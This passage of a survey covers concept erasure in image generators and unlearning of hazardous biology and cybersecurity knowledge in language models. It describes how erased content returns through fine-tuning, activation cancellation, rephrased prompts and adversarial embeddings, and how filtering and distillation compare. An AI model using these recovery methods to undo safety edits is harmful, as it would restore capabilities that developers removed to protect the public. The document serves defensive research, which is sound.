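George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) found similar differences between methods in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They erased golf balls and fine-tuned on ten other subjects, from golf clubs to piano keyboards. A picture of a golf club may well contain a golf ball, which would teach the model the concept again. They therefore made the pictures with a different model, Stable Diffusion 3, used negative prompts to keep golf balls out, and discarded any picture in which a classifier found one. Golf balls still went from 0% to 54% with ESD, from 0% to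 15% with MACE and from 1% to 11% with UCE.

### An automobile in place of an airplane

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found erased concepts in pictures whose prompts didn't mention them. In one example, MACE had erased automobiles and four other kinds of object from a model, but not airplanes. Given the prompt "A photo of an airplane", the model drew a wing lying on the ground. After fine-tuning on unrelated objects, it drew an automobile for the same prompt.

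This was rare, happening in at most 0.8% of about 2,000 prompts with any method, and in 0.3 to 0.4% with MACE, or six to eight pictures. The count includes pictures that gained an erased object during fine-tuning but not those that lost one. Occasional classifier errors could produce rates this low. EraseDiff and SHS had no such cases, although fine-tuning almost completely restored their erased objects when the prompt named them. In the example, the erasure had already damaged the model's concept of an airplane, which may explain the automobile better than resurgence does.

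### Why unrelated training undoes an erasure

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simpler model that estimates the noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix. They represent the erased concept as a set of directions in which this matrix is zero. They prove that fine-tuning pushes the matrix away from zero in those directions if the training signals overlap with them at all. The change can be large in directions where the pictures vary little, because the data do little to constrain the weights there.

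A version with a single direction shows what the proof does and doesn't establish. Let *x* = √*a* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*, as in the earlier description of diffusion models, and let the model estimate the noise as *w* · *x*. The erased model has *w* = 0. The slope of its average squared error is then

−2 · average of (*ε* · *x*) = −2√(1 − *a*)

so training raises *w*. This push is the same whatever the new pictures show, because any model that removes noise has to estimate it in every direction. The best value is

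*w* = √(1 − *a*) / (*aλ* + 1 − *a*)

where *λ* is how much the new pictures vary in this direction. If they contain nothing there, *λ* is 0 and *w* · *x* equals *ε* exactly. The model then treats everything in the erased direction as noise and removes it, so the concept doesn't return. The proof therefore shows that fine-tuning changes weights the erasure had set to zero, but not that the model will draw the concept again. Suriyakumar and colleagues themselves leave open whether the analysis extends to real networks.

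How soon an erased concept returns may depend on which weights the erasure changed. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) took models with a concept erased, fine-tuned them in ten stages, and recorded when the concept returned. Golf balls returned after 50 images in the model erased with ESD-u, which edits the layers outside cross-attention, and at the fourth stage with ESD-x, which edits only cross-attention. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage with ESD-u and never returned with ESD-x. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ESD-u is more fragile because ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u edits.

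The order was reversed in Lu and colleagues' tests with optimised embeddings, where ESD-u resisted much better than ESD-x and UCE was the weakest. An erasure can evidently withstand unusual inputs but not further training, or the other way round. In a model edited with UCE, fine-tuning on captions that never contain the erased name is unlikely to restore the link between the name and the concept, whereas an optimised embedding can produce the concept without the name. That can't be the whole explanation, since ESD-x also works through cross-attention and still failed to keep golf balls erased after fine-tuning.

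UCE's results also depend on how researchers set it up. In Aladawi and colleagues' experiment, a classifier still recognised golf balls in 80% of images after erasure but before any fine-tuning. In George and colleagues' experiment, which redirected "golf ball" to "outdoor activity", the corresponding figure was 1%.

### Four photographs of a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge an erasure by its persistence (how well it survives later fine-tuning) as well as by its initial strength and side effects. The researchers erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on four photographs of one dog so that it could draw that dog.

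They did this in three common ways. DreamBooth ties a new subject to a rare word, LoRA trains the small adapters described above, and Custom Diffusion connects a new concept with a word by changing only selected weights. The table shows how often ordinary prompts still produced the erased concept. ResAlign is an earlier remedy that simulates fine-tuning during erasure, and SHACE is Li and colleagues' method.

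| Erased concept and method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Gun, UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Gun, Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| Gun, ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Gun, SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Nudity, ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| Nudity, UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Nudity, Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
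| Nudity, ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| Nudity, SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Two other methods, FMN and SPM, were weak even before fine-tuning. They left guns in 22 to 26% of images, and fine-tuning raised this to at most 32%. Their nudity rates rose from 44–52% to 52–83%. The erasure of Van Gogh's style was more stable, and no method's failure rate for it rose by more than 10 percentage points.

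Most increases for guns are much smaller than those in *Unstable Unlearning*, perhaps because the fine-tuning was shorter and used only four photographs. The rates for guns are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each rate was based on about 50 images. UCE's rise from 8% to 10% would then be one additional image, and ESD's rise from 2% to 24% would be eleven. The nudity detector also counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so the nudity rates overstate how much explicit content the models produced.

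UCE again held up well for a concept with an obvious name, but its failure rate for nudity nearly doubled. Suriyakumar and colleagues had suggested that UCE works best when a concept is closely tied to particular words, which is true of a celebrity, who has a name, but not of nudity.

The largest changes came with adversarial prompts. Co-Erasing, which had resisted such prompts well in the same group's earlier tests, produced nudity on 12% of them before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, it did so on 77% of one set of adversarial prompts and 84% of another. But fine-tuning doesn't always weaken an erasure. ESD's nudity rate fell from 44% to 34% after Custom Diffusion, and the rate at which it produced guns on one adversarial test halved after DreamBooth.

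### Leaving stable attention heads unedited

SHACE depends on where in the network the erasure takes place. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the original model on five harmless subjects, including a dog, a backpack and a flower. At intervals, they recorded the output of each attention head in the cross-attention layers and found the eight directions in which it varied most. They compared these directions with the original ones using

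similarity = ‖*U*₀ᵀ *U*‖² / 8

where the columns of *U*₀ and *U* are the main directions before and after fine-tuning. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. They also measured how much the strength of each head's output changed. A stable head keeps both its directions and its strength.

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned models after erasing concepts from them, the outputs of the 30 most stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than those of other heads did. They infer that an erasure stored in these heads is easy to undo. SHACE therefore sets the training updates for those 30 heads to zero during the erasure, so that only the other weights change.

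The inference is open to question. If fine-tuning leaves a head alone, one might expect it to leave an erasure stored there alone too. The stable heads could also be closer to the original simply because the erasure had changed them less in the first place. The most useful evidence is an experiment in which Li and colleagues chose different heads to leave unedited, erased guns and then applied DreamBooth:

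| Heads left unedited | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% |

On ordinary prompts, leaving any 30 heads unedited prevented most of the resurgence, and choosing stable heads gave no advantage. On adversarial prompts, the model with stable heads unedited did best after fine-tuning, but it was already far ahead of the models with random or least stable heads unedited. Fine-tuning raised its failure rate by 6 points, compared with 8 for random heads and 10 for the least stable ones. The experiment supports limiting which heads an erasure can change, but gives little reason to think that the stability of those heads is what makes the erasure last.

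SHACE also kept the gun rate at 4% or less on ordinary prompts when the new subject was a person or a vase, and with two fine-tuning methods that had not been used to choose the heads. Adding the stable-head rule to ESD reduced the gun rate after DreamBooth from 24% to 10%. SHACE's developers ran these tests on their own method. ResAlign's nudity rates were higher than SHACE's throughout but rose slightly less.

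Aladawi and colleagues also test their own remedy. They train an already erased model for another 100 steps while blocking changes along the main directions of its activations for things that look like the target, such as pearls, marbles and eggs for golf balls. With this remedy, golf balls erased by ESD-u returned at the fourth stage instead of the first. Van Gogh's style no longer counted as returning, but its recognition rate peaked at 28.6%, just below the 30% threshold. The paper describes the method as a guarantee against later fine-tuning, but golf balls still returned. The blocking applies only during the extra 100 steps, so a user's own training can change the weights in any direction.

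### Recovery or relearning

If an erased concept returns after fine-tuning on pictures that don't contain it, it must have come from something the model retained. Its return after training on pictures of the concept doesn't show this, because the model may be learning it again.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used DreamBooth to fine-tune erased models on the objects that had been erased. The average recognition rate for ten kinds of object rose from 0.5% to 47.0% in models erased with ESD and from 11.2% to 58.3% in those erased with UCE, compared with 74.9% for the original model. Restoring one object took about four minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppress concepts without removing them.

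Quick success fits that conclusion, but DreamBooth is designed to teach models new subjects from a handful of pictures, and some of Liu and Zhang's results also look like new learning. On their measure of artistic style, the original model scored 0.23 for Caravaggio, the model erased with ESD scored 0.10, and the same erased model scored 0.97 after DreamBooth. Recovery alone can't explain a score four times the original. In a second attack, they trained erased models towards noise estimates that favour the concept, and recognition after ESD rose to 76.7%. Their formula appears to take those estimates from the original model. If so, the erased model was trained on outputs from a model that still had the concept.

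Researchers could separate recovery from relearning by giving the same pictures and training steps to a model that never saw the concept. If the erased model learns the concept faster than that model, the erasure left behind information that helps with learning it. None of these studies of Stable Diffusion ran that control, which would require training a large model from scratch on filtered data.

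Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, did run it on much smaller image generators called variational autoencoders. They removed the digit 1 from a model of handwritten digits and male faces from a model of celebrity portraits, using several methods. For comparison, they trained new models without those images. They then trained every model for 50 steps on 20 images of the missing class and computed

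ratio = rise in the unlearned model / rise in the model that never saw the class

where the rise is the increase in the share of generated images that show the class. If the share rises from 0 to 45% in the unlearned model and from 0 to 30% in the other, the ratio is 1.5.

For the digit, the ratios ranged from 0 to 0.32, so the unlearned models learned it more slowly than a model that had never seen it. For male faces, the ratios ranged from 1.33 to 1.53, which suggests those models had retained something. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement, so the differences between methods mean little.

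A high ratio is good evidence of recovery, but a low one, like the digit's, could mean either that the memory is gone or that something is blocking it. An unlearning method can train a model to steer away from a concept, as ESD does, and new training must overcome that before the concept returns.

Mandal and Gottwald did not run the control on their larger diffusion model because of the cost. A cheaper test for Stable Diffusion would be to teach an erased model two subjects of similar difficulty, one it had lost and one invented for the experiment, using the same number of pictures for each. If the model learned the lost subject faster, that would suggest recovery, although some of the difference could arise because no two subjects are equally hard to draw.

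## Removing knowledge from language models

Most attempts to remove knowledge from language models target material that could help someone build a weapon. Several methods lower a model's score on questions about dangerous biology almost to the level of guessing, but training on as few as ten harmless examples can restore most of the score. Such training has much less effect on models that never learned the material. These models are the closest this research comes to a baseline in which knowledge is left out rather than suppressed.

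### The WMDP benchmark

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) couldn't ask for actual instructions for making a weapon in a public test, so in *The WMDP Benchmark* they wrote 3,668 questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing gives an average score of 25%. The model is scored on whichever letter from A to D it gives the highest probability, even if it would refuse to answer in a conversation.

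Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions because they were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion weights, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

Some other unlearning tests first teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them. *ICCU* (2026) notes that WMDP's subject matter overlaps substantially with ordinary training data, so researchers can try to remove knowledge a model already has from its original training.

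### Pushing activations in a random direction

Li and colleagues also developed a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activations whenever the model processes text on the target subject. RMU needs a collection of text on that subject, called a "forget set", and not just its name. For biology, the researchers collected the scientific papers the questions were based on, and for cybersecurity, documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. They used ordinary Wikipedia text as a "retain set".

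Before training, the program picks a random list of numbers *u*, scaled to length 1, and keeps it fixed. It then repeats three steps for a few hundred batches of text:

1. It feeds the model text from the forget set and measures how far the activations *h* at one early layer are from a multiple of *u*: forget loss = average of ‖*h* − *c* · *u*‖².
2. It feeds the model text from the retain set and measures how far the activations have moved from those of a frozen copy, *h*₀: retain loss = average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖².
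3. It adjusts the weights of that layer and the two before it to reduce forget loss + *α* · retain loss.

For Zephyr-7B, *c* was 6.5 and *α* was 1,200. In an invented example where activations have only two numbers and *u* is (0.6, 0.8), the target is (3.9, 5.2). If a token in a virology paper has the activation (1, 0), its forget loss is 2.9² + 5.2² ≈ 35.5, and training pushes the activation towards the target, which is 6.5 times as long. Moving an ordinary token's activation by just 0.1 adds 1,200 × 0.1² = 12 to the loss, so training barely changes the activations for ordinary text.

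An earlier version of RMU pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that a random direction worked just as well, because the effect came from making the activations too large for later layers to process properly. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing of a subject rather than replacing an expert's understanding with a novice's. The edited model still has to recognise the subject, because it must disrupt only the processing of text about that subject.

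The results looked very good. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, also with four options per question:

| Model | Biology, before | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 44.0% | 28.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

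Linear probes on the edited model's activations did only slightly better than chance at finding the right answers. An automated search for adversarial prompts got dangerous answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but had still failed on the edited model after 2,500. The researchers tried this search on only one question per subject. They concluded that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially.

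The paper's appendix has evidence against this. After the method was applied to a related model, Mistral-7B, training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's score. The paper considers preventing such recovery outside the method's purpose, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning last, just before it offers the model to users.

### Writing like a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, does aim for a novice's understanding. It applies the idea behind Erased Stable Diffusion to text, using the model's own judgement of what an expert would write. For each forget-set text, the program computes the next-token probabilities three times: for the text alone, after a prefix attributing it to an expert in, say, bioweapons, and after a prefix attributing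 it to a novice. It combines them into a target:

*P*(target) ∝ *P*(token) · [*P*(token | novice) / *P*(token | expert)]^*η*

Suppose the next token is either a technical term or an everyday word. The probability of the technical term is 0.6 with no prefix, 0.8 for the expert and 0.2 for the novice. With *η* = 1, the technical term gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the everyday word gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the technical term a probability of about 9%. This is lower than the novice's 20%, so the target is even less expert than the novice, just as guidance in an image model exaggerates the difference a description makes. Gandikota and colleagues used *η* = 500, which by this formula nearly rules out any token that the novice is even slightly less likely to use than the expert.

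They then trained a small adapter on layers 4 to 7 to reproduce the target probabilities without any prefix. A second loss kept the model's predictions on other text close to the original ones, and for smaller models a third loss kept their writing fluent.

| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unedited | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
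| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, unedited | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, unedited | 82.4% | 54.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, ELM | 32.1% | 28.0% | 75.7% |

The two methods work about equally well on Zephyr, where Gandikota and colleagues used the edited model that RMU's developers had published. On Llama 3 they had to choose RMU's settings themselves, which may explain some of ELM's lead. ELM was less effective at removing knowledge of a different subject, the Harry Potter books, where it lowered Llama 2's score only from 66.4% to 38.3%.

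The direction of the change matters in ELM, unlike in RMU. When the researchers replaced the expert-and-novice target with a random one, Zephyr still answered 57.9% of the biology questions correctly.

An instruction to answer like a novice would rely on the same judgement by the model. But like an instruction not to mention a topic, it works only while it is in the prompt, and anyone who controls the prompt can delete it. ELM trains the change into the weights. The main experiments compare ELM with other edits, not with a novice instruction, so they don't show how much the training adds while such an instruction is in place.

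In smaller models, ELM also produces something like a refusal. The training for these models included a remark that the concept is harmful, followed by a change of subject. When asked about an Epstein–Barr virus protein, the edited Zephyr moved on to computer viruses and a video game.

### How refusal training gets the same score

According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally leave a model unable to show the unwanted behaviour, even when someone tries to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, or after a little further training.

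Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested three protected versions of Zephyr-7B against some of these demands. One was the published RMU model. For the second, they used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes correct answers to dangerous questions less likely. The third had only learned to refuse such questions, through the same direct preference optimisation that Castricato and colleagues used to teach models to avoid a topic. The researchers then trained each model a little further, either on five examples from the forget set or on ten from a retain set of harmless subjects, such as general biology. The table shows biology scores, where guessing gives 25%:

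| Protection | No further training | Five dangerous examples | Ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

As with the erased celebrities, the models must have kept most of the knowledge, because they couldn't have learned it from ten texts on harmless subjects. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three recovered completely.

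Refusal training produced the lowest score of the three, even though it teaches a model to decline and isn't meant to remove knowledge. A benchmark score near 25% therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or just declines to give the answer.

Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without further training. While the edited model ran, they cancelled the change that RMU makes to its activations, which raised its score to 64.7%, as high as the unedited model's. This is avoidance in the sense Lu and colleagues use for image models. The result also fits how RMU works, since the edit disrupts the early layers and leaves the later ones unchanged.

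NPO resisted most of the attacks in the study better than RMU did, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. The exception was the logit lens, which recovered a score of 38.6% from NPO and 31.8% from RMU. NPO also did more damage, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%. Similarly, in image models, some of the erasures that best resist attack do the most harm to unrelated pictures.

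Users who can only type prompts have recovered some knowledge too. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on unlearned material more than tenfold. On four-option questions, an increase that large is possible only if accuracy starts below 10%, far worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the lowest scores may therefore have come from models that no longer answered in the required form. The researchers also found that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance.

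Knowledge removed with ELM appears harder to recover. When its developers trained the edited Zephyr on the forget set, the biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2% and the cybersecurity score from 27.2% to 29.4%, well short of the original 64.4% and 44.3%. But these are single results from the method's own developers, and a more determined attempt might recover more.

### Training on some facts and testing others

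None of the studies of Stable Diffusion could fully separate recovery from relearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a simple way to do so with language models. They collected facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the model gets those right, it can't have learned them from the retraining.

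They tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while keeping it good at the retain set. There were 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

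For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities.

This ratio makes the recovery look slightly more complete than it is, because even a model that knew nothing would get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 57%, so the unlearned model still has about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

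Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. On the dates of historical events, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of what it was supposed to have forgotten. They also tested a model edited with RepNoise, a method designed to resist further training. After they tried many learning rates and training lengths, it scored as well as the original model did with the same retraining. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim of resistance based on one or two attempts, including ELM's.

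The results were different for invented facts. The researchers taught the model random birthdays for made-up people, then tried to remove that knowledge. RMU again mostly failed, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the model originally knew nearly all the birthdays, that is only about ten points above guessing, so these methods may have removed most of what it had learned. Deeb and Roger suspect that a late, brief round of training is easier to reverse. A benchmark built on invented facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on real knowledge.

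As a control, a model that had never learned the birthdays scored 31.2% in the best of several runs after retraining on the birthdays outside the test. The retraining therefore taught it little or nothing about the ones in the test.

### Damage to harmless knowledge nearby

The small drop in MMLU scores hides large losses in a few subjects. These are the results for Yi-34B before and after RMU:

| MMLU subject | Before | After |
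|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| Computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| College biology | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| College computer science | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| All 57 subjects | 72.6% | 70.6% |

The virology questions are introductory, so the model lost both knowledge that might help an attacker and knowledge that a nursing student needs. As Li and colleagues suggest, a company could offer the unedited model to approved researchers, but it would have to verify their identities.

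The damage is hard to avoid with RMU. The retain set consisted of general Wikipedia text, which did little to preserve the model's knowledge of basic virology. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets on harmless biology and computing but found that RMU worked better without them, because training on text so close to the target tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.

The same happened with less sensitive subjects. When the researchers removed knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B, its score on law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Economics was easier to isolate. The economics score fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, while the econometrics score fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

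ELM also slightly lowered scores on subjects close to the target. The method depends on restricting the edit to a small adapter. When Gandikota and colleagues let training change the chosen layers freely, the biology score fell to 25.4%, almost exactly chance, but the MMLU score also fell, to 45.2%.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

An alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

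Their filter also starts from a list of names, but people give the list to a sorting program rather than to the model being trained. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then judge the rest by their meaning. The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded all the remaining documents, which made up 8.4% of those in the main phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

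O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after initial training withstood. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

An attack using 300 million tokens is large, but that is only about 0.05% of each model's original training data, so a richer attacker could train on more. The models were also fairly weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions, well below Zephyr-7B's score. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, and this experiment can't show how often that would happen.

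The method's main disadvantage is that developers must decide before training what knowledge to remove. A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to train it again from the start.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use very small models to explain why editing a finished model so often fails. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English only. The second model shows what perfect unlearning of Korean would look like.

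Next, they trained the bilingual model to give the same next-token probabilities as the English-only one, on both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. They did the same with a new model with random weights. Finally, they taught all three models Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. A similar experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

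Before the Korean lessons, the three models behaved almost identically, so a test of their answers would have found no important difference, even though their weights differed. The comparison is better evidence than a high score after retraining because it includes models that never knew Korean.

In practice, nobody has a perfectly ignorant model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and then trained a new model to imitate the result, a form of distillation. The new model learns from the unlearned model's outputs, which the suppressed knowledge hardly affects, so most of that knowledge isn't passed on. With each of three unlearning methods, including RMU, the copies relearned the material more slowly than the models they imitated, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it. However, the quality of the copy depends on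 the model it imitates. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the original with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and copying its outputs helped less.

Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned one and repairing it. Their method, called UNDO, mixes each weight with random noise *N*:

new weight = (1 − *α*) · old weight + *α* · *β* · *N*

With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.26. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. A higher *α* destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest. At its strongest setting on the small tasks, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much compute. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the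 training data. It also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

Filtering and distillation are both harder to undo than RMU. RMU leaves most of the network intact, so further training only has to reverse a small change, and harmless text can be enough to do that. A filtered model has nothing to restore and a distilled model has little, so an attacker has to supply the knowledge and train the model on it. Relearning is still possible, but it takes closer to the amount of training needed to teach the subject for the first time.

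### When the prompt contains the information

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't help if the user can supply that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, such as text from a search tool. The models had learned to read and reason about biology in general, which was enough to apply such a passage. Distilled models presumably have the same weakness, since they also learn to use what they read.

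O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering of the training data with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts the activations that dangerous text produces. Circuit breaking can therefore respond to a dangerous passage in the prompt, whereas a model protected only by filtering processes the passage like any other text. The two defences complemented each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the information in the prompt.

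How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker already has. A filtered model with no search tool gives little help to someone who doesn't know where to find the dangerous papers. If the model can search the web, the developer also has to control what the search returns.

### Methods from 2026

More recent work has not settled which way of editing a finished model is best. *SAUL* (2026) compares four newer methods on Zephyr-7B, each tuned to bring the average WMDP score close to 25%:

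| Method | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|
| SAUL | 54.2% |
| BLUR | 54.0% |
| Sharp Min-Max | 53.5% |
| Relearning-resilient | 41.4% |

The unedited model scores about 58%, so the first three methods lose roughly four points of general knowledge. RMU lost only one point in its developers' tests, but its average WMDP score there was about 30%, so it had removed less of the targeted knowledge. The fourth method, which is named for resistance to relearning, does by far the most damage. These scores were measured before any further training, so they can't show whether that damage comes with any resistance. However, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) concludes from its review of earlier work that targeted training can often recover unlearned knowledge and that much of it may remain in the weights.

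For a company that publishes its models' weights, filtering currently has the strongest evidence. UNDO is promising for models that already exist, but its most detailed results come from models thousands of times smaller than the largest ones in use. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could apply each new unlearning method to the unfiltered model, train the result and the filtered model on the same text, and see which recovers the missing knowledge first.
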